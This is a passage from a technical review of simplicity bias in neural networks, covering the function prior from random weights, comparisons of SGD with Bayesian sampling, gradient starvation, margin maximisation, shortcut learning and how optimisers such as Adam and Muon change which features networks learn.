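To see what the bias contributes, the team also imposed an external cap on complexity. They chose a target, gave the learner 100 of the 128 labels, and discarded every solution above the cap. For a random learner, they could check all 2²⁸ ways to fill in the other 28 labels. For the networks, they trained thousands of copies and rejected those whose solutions exceeded the cap.

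When the cap was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training data. All of them made the fewest errors when the cap equalled the target's complexity. As the cap rose further, the random learner's error grew linearly, as expected from the Occam bound. The error of the network with spread 1 barely changed. That network hardly ever used the complex functions that the higher cap allowed, and in 10,000 runs it found no solution with a Lempel-Ziv complexity above about 70. The network with spread 8 found none below about 70.

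This is the soft bias that Wilson recommends, arising without an added penalty. The network can express every function, but on simple targets it behaves much as if it had been designed using a rough estimate of the target's complexity.

### Predicting what training will find

If the prior is responsible, one should be able to predict the outcome of training from the prior and the data alone. Bayes' rule gives the prediction. Training data S rule out every function that gets a label wrong and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, so a function that fits has the posterior probability

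P(f|S) = P(f)/P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. This is the distribution one would get by drawing random weights again and again and keeping only the networks that happen to label the training data correctly.

Nobody can calculate this for 2¹²⁸ functions one by one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity. A function with error rate ε has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of surviving m random training examples. If it is wrong on 10% of inputs, it survives 32 examples about 3% of the time, 64 examples 0.1% of the time, and 100 examples 0.003% of the time. At each level of complexity the team took the five functions with the lowest error and averaged their chances of survival. They then multiplied by the prior:

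P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m.

The first factor depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the weights, and the second only on the target and the amount of data, m. Neither depends on SGD. The second factor peaks near the complexity of the target, more sharply as m grows.

The prediction was close to the complexities of the functions that SGD found, for three targets, several training set sizes and both weight spreads. Mingard and colleagues measured the gap by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence between prediction and result averaged 0.27 for one kind of network and 0.28 for the other, compared with 2.26 between the two networks' results. Using one function or 50 at each level instead of five made little difference.

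The predictions don't match the results exactly. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee asked twice for a statistical test to show that the two did not differ significantly. The published test found that the averages of the two very probably differed in all but two cases. Calculating ε also requires knowing the target, so the method can explain a result but can't predict how a network will do on an unsolved problem.

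### Is SGD close to random sampling?

The prediction works only if SGD chooses among the functions that fit in roughly the proportions that random sampling would. Valle Pérez and colleagues had simply assumed this in 2018, when they used the prior to limit a network's expected error ε:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1).

The larger the share of random networks that fit the data, the lower the limit on the error rate. The limits followed the real error rates fairly well for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

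Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the assumption directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They used SGD to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones in 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated the training a million times, recorded the network's labels on the same 100 test images after each run, and counted how often each labelling appeared. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible labellings.

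Randomly drawn weights would practically never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers used a Gaussian process for the other side of the comparison. As the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, its outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint bell-curve distribution, and one can calculate how the training labels change that distribution. The researchers drew a million labellings from the updated distribution.

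The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two methods' probabilities for each labelling usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Labellings that both methods found made up 97.7% of SGD's runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's draws. On average, SGD mislabelled 1.88% of the test images, and the Gaussian process, which involves no gradient descent, mislabelled 1.61%.

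The figure of 10³⁰ makes this agreement look more impressive than it is. Both methods make only one or two errors per 100 images, and Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images are nearly independent, so multiplying the error probabilities for individual images gives an estimate of the probability of a whole labelling. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same few digits will therefore produce the same few labellings. Still, it is informative that SGD and a random sampler misclassify the same digits equally often. The team also tried the neural tangent kernel, a theory that does model gradient descent, for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. The labellings it produced accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's runs, a poorer match than the Gaussian process gave.

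The correspondence also held for several variants of SGD, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for film reviews, with smaller differences that depended on details such as the batch size. More recently, Hennick and De Baerdemacker, in *Almost Bayesian*, modelled long runs of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, under reasonable settings, SGD settles into a tempered (flatter or more peaked) version of the Bayesian distribution over weights, adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each region.

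### Which parts of the network set the bias

The strength of the bias depends on the architecture and on the spread of the random weights. In tanh networks, a larger spread and more layers both weaken it. In ReLU networks, the spread hardly matters because larger weights mostly scale the output up without changing its sign. For infinitely wide ReLU networks, the bias towards truth tables with mostly 0s or mostly 1s provably grows with the number of layers.

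*Neural Redshift*, a 2024 paper by Damien Teney and three co-authors, examined untrained networks more broadly. It found that most weight settings of a given architecture produce functions of one characteristic complexity, which is often low, as Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) report in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. *Neural Redshift* attributes the preference for simple functions to particular components, such as ReLU units, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the activity within a layer). Simplicity bias would then be a property of popular designs rather than of neural networks in general. The tanh networks with a spread of 8 are consistent with this view, since their characteristic complexity is high.

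Changes to the architecture can also help with a specific kind of data. In experiments on pictures of clothing, Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, to a convolutional network. The average error fell from 2.25% to 1.96%. The most probable labelling with a single error became more probable both under the Gaussian process and after training, so the improvement was visible in the prior.

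Strengthening the general bias towards simplicity proved much harder. With spreads well below 1, tanh is nearly a straight line and the network behaves like one with a single layer. Its bias was slightly weaker than at a spread of 1, and its error rates after training were about the same.

One result in the *Supplementary Information* fits this account less well. Mingard and colleagues trained ReLU networks that had practically the same prior over functions but differed in the spread of their starting weights. With cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classification, the spread made little difference, as expected. With squared distance from the targets +1 and −1, the networks with large starting weights generalised badly, which the researchers attribute to a smaller margin, the distance between the training examples and the decision boundary. Networks with the same prior can therefore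 have very different error rates, depending on their starting weights and the error measure used in training.

### From seven bits to images

A referee of the 2025 paper called the set-up "extremely unrealistic", since nobody uses a ten-layer network on seven bits, and suggested that the title should mention only such networks. The authors replied that physicists learned a great deal about magnets from the Ising model, even though it leaves out nearly everything about real ones. They argued that the question of why a network doesn't overfit already arises when it can fit 64 labels in 2⁶⁴ ways. They added an experiment with 128 input bits. Given enough examples, networks with a small spread learned to copy the first bit, while the more complex targets became impossible to learn from the available data.

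The evidence for images is less direct, because the team could not calculate the second factor of its prediction and instead argues from the resemblance to the seven-bit results. As in those results, networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images did worse as the weight spread and the number of layers increased. Random networks with a larger spread also produced more complex functions. When the team gave some training images random labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the small spread shrank.

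For images, Mingard and colleagues also had to change their measure of complexity to the critical sample ratio, the share of images so close to a decision boundary that a small change can alter the predicted label. This ratio correlates with Lempel-Ziv complexity on bit strings, but they knew of no such comparison for MNIST or CIFAR-10.

Lempel-Ziv complexity has its own problems. The researchers apply it to a function written as a string of 128 labels, with the inputs in ascending binary order, and a different order would give different values. Their formula averages the number of phrases counted reading forwards and backwards, then multiplies by 7. The most complex strings score as high as 179, although any 128-bit string can be written down in little more than 128 bits. The measure therefore stretches the upper end of the scale, and the networks' real P(K) may be less flat than it appears.

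Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlates with the length of its shortest logical formula, using operations such as AND and OR, and with measures related to sensitivity. The contrast between spreads 1 and 8 also appears when complexity is measured by formula length. The bias is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one compression method, but it is still unclear which kind of simplicity the networks prefer. The two-bit parity never turned up in 10⁸ draws, although it has low Lempel-Ziv complexity and a short formula.

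A network can still learn a function with a low prior probability if it trains on enough of the inputs. On the parity of all five bits, a network with spread 1 trained on 16 of the 32 inputs did worse than random guessing. The no-free-lunch theorem requires such failures somewhere, to offset the network's success on simple targets. But when Mingard and colleagues trained a network on 100 of the 128 seven-bit inputs, it learned both the parity of all seven bits and the function that compares the last two. With so many labels known, few functions with a higher prior still fit the data.

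### Training without gradients

The most direct test of the prior is guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data, without using gradient descent. Any success on new inputs must then come from the prior and the data. If the target has a prior probability of one in a million, the method needs about a million guesses, so it effectively chooses from a million hypotheses. With 1,000 training examples, the Occam bound would then limit the error to roughly 1.7% at 95% confidence.

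Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022 that solutions which generalise well take up most of the volume of weight space in which networks fit the data. Under this "volume hypothesis", the particular path SGD takes is secondary. Peleg and Hein disagreed in 2024. In their guess-and-check experiments, with two classes and at most 32 training examples, networks found by random guessing did worse than those trained by SGD. They attributed Chiang and colleagues' more favourable results to how the starting weights were set and the error was scaled. In 2026 Yang and colleagues again supported the hypothesis, using a sampling method from molecular physics and far more data, although in one of their examples the effect disappeared in wide networks.

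Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. Guess-and-check would take impossibly long with hundreds of images, so they borrowed the Wang-Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It wanders through the possible weight settings, here by flipping a few weights at a time between +1 and −1, and keeps an estimate g(A, Q) of how many settings give A correct training labels and Q correct test labels. It accepts each move with probability

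min(1, g(current)/g(proposed)).

Every visit to a pair (A, Q) raises g, the estimate for that pair, which pushes the walk towards pairs it has rarely visited. Once the visits are spread evenly across pairs, g measures how common each pair is. Among the settings that fit all the training images, the most common value of Q is the test accuracy of a typical random solution. The longest run took 645 hours.

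The table gives test accuracy, as a percentage, for the smallest network, which has about 76,000 weights. There are ten classes, so guessing would score 10%.

| Training images | MNIST: typical random solution | MNIST: gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST: typical random solution | Fashion-MNIST: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
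| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Random solutions do far better than guessing, which is good evidence that the prior is useful, but gradient descent does better still. Pakman and colleagues emphasise that gradient descent's lead generally shrinks as the amount of data grows, falling from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST and from 27.1 to 9.1 on Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). They conclude that the training algorithm matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more when data are plentiful.

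The trend in error counts is less clear. With 30 MNIST images, the typical random solution makes 1.7 times as many errors as the network trained by gradient descent, and with 600 images, 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. On MNIST, gradient descent shows no sign of becoming irrelevant, at least up to 600 images.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, by contrast, random sampling did slightly better than SGD on the same digits. The experiment used 10,000 training images, which fits the idea that the gap closes with more data. But it also used two classes instead of ten, and the theory of infinitely wide networks in place of random draws. Pakman and colleagues doubt that this theory carries over to practical networks, though their own networks are also unusual because their weights can only be +1 or −1. Nobody has yet compared SGD with direct random sampling on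 networks of ordinary width with ordinary weights and thousands of training examples.

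## The preference added by gradient training

Guess-and-check draws a new set of weights on each try, whereas gradient descent changes one set a little at a time, so its early changes affect which errors are left to correct. Gradient descent is therefore more likely to find functions it can reach quickly than others that would fit the data just as well.

### Why strong patterns come first

Researchers can calculate exactly how training proceeds in a two-layer linear network. The network multiplies the input x by a weight matrix U and the result by another matrix V, so its output is VUx. A network with a single matrix could compute the same functions, but it would learn them differently.

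The singular value decomposition splits the relation between inputs and correct outputs in the training data into components, each linking one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. A component's strength, s, measures how much the two patterns vary together. In a table of animals and their properties, a strong component might separate birds from fish, and a weaker one robins from canaries.

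Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations for such networks. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, give a short derivation for networks that start from very small weights and minimise the squared error on uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. If σ is the amount of a component that the network has learned so far, then

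dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ).

The factor s − σ is the remaining error. The factor σ arises because the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weights, so learning is slow while both are small and speeds up as they grow. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

σ(t) = s / (1 + (s/σ(0) − 1)e^(−2st)),

and the time it takes to rise is roughly proportional to 1/s.

If two components have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at σ = 0.001, the strong one reaches half its final value at time 1.0 and the weak one at time 3.5. When the strong one is 99% complete, the weak one is only about 2% complete. With a single layer, the equation would be dσ/dt = s − σ, and both would reach the halfway point at time 0.7. The data are the same in both cases, so the second layer makes the network learn the components one after the other.

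Between the two rises, the network is close to a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero although other settings give lower error. A graph of the error shows a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. On the plateau, the network uses only the strong component, so it computes a simpler function than the final one. The review *Neural networks* (2023) notes that linear networks also reproduce much of how infants' concepts develop, including the progression from broad categories to finer ones.

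Later theory extends the result to networks used in practice. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, cover fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. They call a function simple if a network needs few hidden units to express it, and gradient descent adds units to the solution in stages. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that the best route away from the first saddle point in a deep ReLU network favours one dominant component in the deeper layers. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves a simplicity bias without assuming any special structure in the data. Most of these results assume small starting weights, so they apply less to networks that start with large ones.

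### Low frequencies and near-linear functions

Experiments had already shown a similar order in ordinary networks. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest frequency had ten times the amplitude of the lowest and so contributed far more to the error. Part of their explanation is that a network needs large weights to produce rapid variation, and gradient descent can only enlarge the weights gradually. In a simplified two-layer setting, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning time proportional to the square of the frequency.

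Rahaman and colleagues added wave-shaped noise to the targets for MNIST digits. Low-frequency noise damaged the network's performance on held-out images, but high-frequency noise did much less harm if training stopped early, because by then the network had learned the digits but not the noise.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found the same bias in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But lower-frequency functions did not always generalise better. Changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to lower the function's frequency near the examples of each class while raising it overall.

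Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, found that a linear classifier could account for almost all of a network's improvement in the first passes through the data. The network kept what it had learned at this stage even when training continued to zero error. Belrose and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reported that networks also learn simple statistics of the data, such as the average brightness of each pixel, before more complicated relations between pixels.

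To explain a lasting preference by the order in which a network learns features, one also has to explain why it never fully learns the later ones. If training continued until the network had learned every useful feature, the order would hardly affect the final function.

### How an early feature blocks later ones

The cross-entropy loss on a single example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The example's pull on the network's output is proportional to 1 − p, so it falls by a factor of fifty when p rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

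Suppose that colour and shape both predict the label, and that the network learns colour first. Once colour alone raises the predicted probability of the correct label from 0.5 to 0.99 on most images, those images contribute a fiftieth as much as before to the weights that could detect shape. Shape remains just as predictive, but the network has little error left to learn it from. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", in a case where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one.

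Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated this preference with two crescents of points in a plane, one for each class. When the crescents interlocked, a two-layer network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the crescents were moved slightly apart, so that a straight line could just pass between them, the network relied on the horizontal position and largely ignored the vertical one, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and several other standard adjustments did not restore the curve.

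They also prove a version of the effect for very wide networks with two classes and two coupled features. If z₂ is the trained network's response to the weaker feature and s₁ is the strength of the stronger one, then

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0.

Strengthening one feature thus reduces the network's final use of the other, although nothing about the other feature has changed.

The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's outputs. This keeps the network from becoming very confident, so examples it already classifies correctly continue to influence the weights. On Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour is correlated with its label in training but mostly contradicts it in the test, ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. The penalised network still learned the colour, but was less confident about it,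 so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour.

However, Colored MNIST is weak evidence for starvation. Its creators deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so shape predicts the training label 75% of the time, while colour predicts it about 85% of the time. A learner that only maximised training accuracy would also rely on colour. The researchers also tuned every method on the test set, and they present the result only as a test of what the penalty can do.

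CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, provides a better test because the label, blond or dark hair, is visible in every picture. Gender is a shortcut feature, since blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary network classified 94.6% of all test images correctly, but only 40.4% of those showing blond men. Adding a version of the penalty tuned separately for each class raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%.

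Gradient starvation can also be useful, because when the dominant feature is reliable, it keeps the network from learning weaker features that might only fit noise. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harm with a borrowed example, a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so nothing in training leads it to learn chess. The researchers see no harm in learning to follow the arrows, as long as the network also learns chess.

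### The drift towards the largest margin

Training with cross-entropy keeps changing a classifier's weights after it has fitted every training example. Take a linear classifier, which predicts the label y = +1 or −1 from the sign of w·x. Its loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w·x). If every prediction is correct, doubling w lowers the loss without changing any prediction, because the predictions depend only on the direction of w. The loss never reaches a minimum, so the weights grow without limit.

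Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where that direction ends up. Whatever the starting weights, it converges to that of the vector ŵ that solves

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

The vector ŵ gives the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. The margin equals 1/‖ŵ‖, so maximising it means finding the smallest weights that keep every example on the correct side by a fixed amount. Gradient descent therefore favours simple solutions, as measured by the size of the weights, even without a penalty on large weights.

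This is again because well-classified examples lose their influence. When m is large, an example's pull is close to e^(−m). Suppose two examples have m = 1 and m = 2. If the weights grow tenfold, these values become 10 and 20, and the first example pulls about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as hard as the second. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect the boundary's direction.

The weights approach their final direction extremely slowly. After t steps the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the distance from that direction shrinks only as 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the remaining distance. This may explain why continuing to train can help long after the errors on the training data have disappeared.

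The theorem covers linear classifiers, but *Position* (2026) cites an extension to a broad class of deep networks, with experiments on MNIST and CIFAR in which the margin kept growing after training error reached zero. In a deep network, this margin is measured among the activities of hidden units. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that it can be large while the margin among the inputs is small, as it was for the separated crescents.

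### A shortcut preferred to a perfect feature

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, constructed a problem in which preferring a large margin leads a classifier to rely on the wrong feature. Each input consists of 300 numbers, and its label is +1 or −1. The first number is a shortcut feature, +10 or −10, whose sign matches the label in 90% of training examples. The second is the core feature, which always equals the label. The other 298 are random noise. The core feature is perfectly predictive, but the shortcut is more available because its values are ten times as large.

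A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, it scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. A classifier that copied the second number would have made no errors on either set.

The size of the weights explains the result. To reach m = 1, the classifier needs a weight of 1 with the core feature alone but only 0.1 with the shortcut, and the square of the smaller weight is a hundred times smaller. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on about 100 training examples, but the classifier can memorise these using the noise inputs. It multiplies each exception's noise vector by its label, adds the results, and uses a small multiple of the sum as its weights on the noise. The effect on each exception grows with the number of noise inputs, d.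 On the other examples, the contributions mostly cancel and grow only as √d, so memorising the exceptions does little damage there.

Puli and colleagues prove that, if there are enough noise inputs and the shortcut's values are large enough, this mixture has smaller weights than any solution that relies more on the core feature. New examples contain different noise, so what the classifier memorised doesn't help with them. In the experiment, the classifier was right on about 90% of new examples that agreed with the shortcut and 30% of the rest.

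The two measures of simplicity conflict here. The core rule has a much shorter description because it copies a single number, while the learned rule uses 300 weights. Gradient descent arrived at the learned rule, which has small weights. This didn't depend on spare capacity, as there were more than three times as many examples as weights. But the theorem holds only if the number of inputs exceeds the number of exceptions by a factor that grows slowly with the data, so it doesn't cover training sets far larger than the number of inputs.

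Puli and colleagues propose changing the loss to one that falls as m rises to a threshold and increases beyond it. They do this because the core feature gives the same value of m on every example, and no other linear classifier in this problem does so when there are more examples than inputs. One such loss, σ-stitch, follows the ordinary loss up to the threshold and then runs it in reverse. Another is the squared-output penalty of spectral decoupling.

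They tested these losses on CelebA, on Waterbirds (pictures of land and water birds, with the background as the shortcut) and on CivilComments (online comments labelled as toxic or not, with mentions of demographic groups as the shortcut). The table shows accuracy in the worst group, where a group is one combination of label and shortcut. The first figure in each cell is for models tuned using group labels, and the second is for models tuned without them.

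| Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Squared-output penalty | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

The new losses did better throughout, though each figure averages only two seeds. The improvement on CelebA is much smaller than the one Pezeshki and colleagues reported, mainly because ordinary training scored 72.8% in this comparison and 40.4% in theirs. Tuning probably explains much of the gap between those two scores. Puli and colleagues found that the step size and the weight decay could change the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. They think large values of both make training too unstable for the margins to keep growing, which would have much the same effect as their losses.

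The two teams explain the success of the squared-output penalty differently. Puli and colleagues object that a key assumption of the starvation theory fails in their linear problem, where the penalty still works. They also argue that the order of learning explains only the early part of training, not why the network doesn't switch to the better feature later. Their own theory explains this for linear classifiers by showing that the final solution itself favours the shortcut. For deep networks, the evidence is that the new losses help, which either theory would predict.

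### How Adam and SGD differ

Soudry and colleagues note that their result depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a very common choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Weights with small gradients then move about as fast as weights with large ones, which should help the model learn weak features as quickly as strong ones.

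Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared Adam with gradient descent on three clouds of points in a plane. One class is a single cloud on the left, and the other is two clouds on the right, one above the other. The best boundary bends around the single cloud. With gradient descent, the hidden units of a two-layer ReLU network all aligned with the horizontal axis, which produced a straight boundary. With Adam, the units aligned with three directions, which produced a bent boundary. The team proved this contrast for unlimited data, a simplified loss and a version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. The better boundary made little difference on ordinary test data, where Adam's accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher in one experiment.

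The gap was much wider when a shortcut failed. In one task, the network had to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2. Every 0 had a small red patch in the corner, and every 1 or 2 had a green one. With the colours swapped in the test images, the network trained with SGD was right on 66.6% of them and the one trained with Adam on 86%. A purely linear model agreed with the SGD network on 95.5% of the test images and with the Adam network on 84%, so the SGD network had apparently learned something closer to a linear rule.

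They saw the same pattern in images that join a digit to a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle always determines the label, and the digit matches the label 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised these scores to 71.0% and 84.7%, so both networks had already learned a good deal about the vehicles but made little use of it.

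Adam doesn't always have this effect. It was one of the adjustments that failed to restore the curved boundary between the crescents in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) also reports an extreme preference for the simplest feature across several optimisers.

### Muon and the loss of the step-by-step order

Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 language model, evens out the learning speeds more thoroughly. It splits the update for a whole matrix of weights into components, as in the linear network above, and gives them all approximately equal strength. Dragutinović and colleagues analysed a simplified version without momentum (the carrying over of part of each step into the next). In the two-layer linear network, each component then follows

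σ(t) = min(t², s).

With Muon, components of strength 4 and 1 grow together until time 1, when the weaker one is fully learned. The stronger one takes until time 2. Muon avoids the plateaus and trains faster, but the network no longer passes through a stage where it has learned only the strongest pattern.

To see how this affects the choice of features, the researchers added a single bright pixel to every MNIST image, in a different place for each of the ten digits, so that the digit's shape and the pixel's position both predict the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network with each optimiser and then tested it on images in which the pixel belonged to a different digit. The network trained with SGD followed the shape more often than the pixel, even when trained ten times as long, while the network trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. Both networks had information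 about both features in their last hidden layer, so they differed in how much weight they gave to each.

The researchers then varied the brightness of the pixel, which changes its availability but not its predictivity. They recorded each network's best accuracy during training, tested on digits without the pixel. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright. The researchers' explanation is that SGD concentrates on the stronger feature, which is the shape when the pixel is faint and the pixel when it is bright, while Muon learns both at once in either case. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel.

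This result is compatible with the findings of Vasudeva and colleagues, although the two appear to conflict. Vasudeva and colleagues argue that SGD's simplicity bias makes networks rely on shortcuts and that Adam makes them more robust. They chose tasks in which the shortcut was the simpler feature, so SGD's preference for the dominant feature was harmful. They also say that simplicity bias can be beneficial and that they don't recommend one optimiser for every purpose. Dragutinović and colleagues reply that no single optimiser is best for every task with a shortcut, and in their basic experiment SGD outperformed both Adam and Muon. The pixel experiment rules out the more general claim that SGD always learns the shortcut first.

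In another experiment, the step-by-step order helped a network find a rule shared by several tasks. The network had seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven outputs. All inputs passed through one hidden layer, and the correct answer depended only on the number. Dragutinović and colleagues trained the network on 14 of the 49 possible pairings of source and output. The network trained with SGD also worked on the other 35. The one trained with Simplified Muon fitted the 14 pairings equally well but failed on the rest because it had memorised each pairing separately.

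With SGD, a representation used for all the pairings receives gradients from all of them, so it grows faster than a representation used for only one. Simplified Muon removes this advantage by evening out the updates. The hidden layer trained with SGD had about four active components, as many as the task requires, while the layer trained with simplified Muon had many more.

The team obtained a similar result with a small Transformer that had to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of various sizes. After training on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, the model trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, but the one trained with Muon could not. SGD lost this advantage when the researchers switched to cross-entropy, added layer normalisation or added the feedforward layers that Transformers normally contain. The experiment shows that the choice of optimiser can decide whether a network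 finds a shared rule, but it gives little reason to expect that SGD would do better in a full-sized language model.

### How much the prior still explains

*SimBa* (2024) recounts that researchers first attributed simplicity bias mainly to SGD, and only later to the architecture as well. Their effects are hard to separate because both often favour the same functions. Rahaman and colleagues trained their network on sine waves, then shifted its weights by small random amounts. The high frequencies deteriorated much sooner than the low ones. A network needs finely adjusted weights to produce high frequencies, so random weights seldom produce them. Gradient descent also learns them late. This overlap may partly explain why SGD and random sampling chose such similar labellings of handwritten digits.

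In the problem that Puli and colleagues constructed, too, random weights already favour the shortcut. If all 300 weights come from the same distribution, the shortcut typically has ten times as much influence on the output as the core feature, because its values are ten times as large. The drift towards a large margin then preserves this initial preference.

The prior is the same for every optimiser, so it cannot explain why SGD and Adam differ by 19 points on the digits with coloured patches, or why SGD and Muon favour different features in the same images. Mingard and colleagues also found a dependence on starting weights with squared error. This fits the theory of gradient descent better than it fits the prior, because learning one component at a time requires small starting weights.

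The evidence for the prior came mostly from test images like those used in training, on which a shortcut usually agrees with the core feature. The prior may therefore explain most of a network's success on familiar data without determining which feature the network uses, so that can depend on the optimiser. The comparisons with random sampling did not include a task in which two features both fit the training labels but predicted different labels on new data, so they do not show which feature a randomly drawn network would use.

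## When the simplest feature is not the most predictive

To find out which of two features a network uses, researchers need data in which they control how well each one predicts the label. This is difficult with ordinary photographs, because an object's colour, shape and texture are usually correlated. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, therefore created their own images. Each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, at a random position and angle, so the researchers could choose how well each feature predicted the label.

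### Features that can be read before training

They began with untrained versions of two standard networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. A decoder, also called a probe, is a small classifier trained to identify a feature from the activity of a network's hidden units while the network's weights stay fixed. In the upper layers of the untrained networks, linear decoders identified colour best, then shape, then texture. They identified colour without error from AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

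Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. When the features were colour and shape, decoders could read colour almost perfectly from the trained networks, but shape much less well. In some layers of AlexNet, they read shape less well than before training. When the features were shape and texture, the networks favoured shape. In both cases, the networks favoured the feature that was easier to decode before training, so researchers can use a few decoders on an untrained network to predict, with little compute, which feature it will favour.

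In a second experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 bits. The first 16 bits carried an easy feature, which a single layer can compute, and the other 16 carried a hard one, a kind of parity that needs hidden layers. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did, from 50% to 100%. To see which feature a trained network relied on, they tested the network on strings in which the other feature carried no information. The networks already preferred the easy feature when it matched the label 80% of the time, even though the hard one was more predictive.

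These networks had only 256 training examples, which may be too few to make a hard feature worth learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as training data increases. But a shortage of examples cannot explain every case where a network prefers a simpler, less predictive feature.

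### A perfect feature that goes unused

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Harshay Shah and four co-authors measured a feature's simplicity by the number of flat pieces in the decision boundary it requires, one of the measures that Paren lists. Their simplest feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, with a small gap around zero, so one cut separates the classes. A "slab" feature is a number whose range is divided into stretches that alternate between the two classes. Five slabs require four cuts, and seven require six. Each feature perfectly predicts the class on its own.

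A typical input had 50 such numbers, one simple and 49 with five slabs each. The researchers rotated the data at random, so that no feature corresponded to a single input. They then trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. To test which features each network used, they randomised a feature by replacing its value in every test example with the value from another example picked at random. This keeps the feature's values realistic but removes their connection with the label. The network depended on the feature if accuracy drops to 50%, and did not use it if accuracy stays the same.

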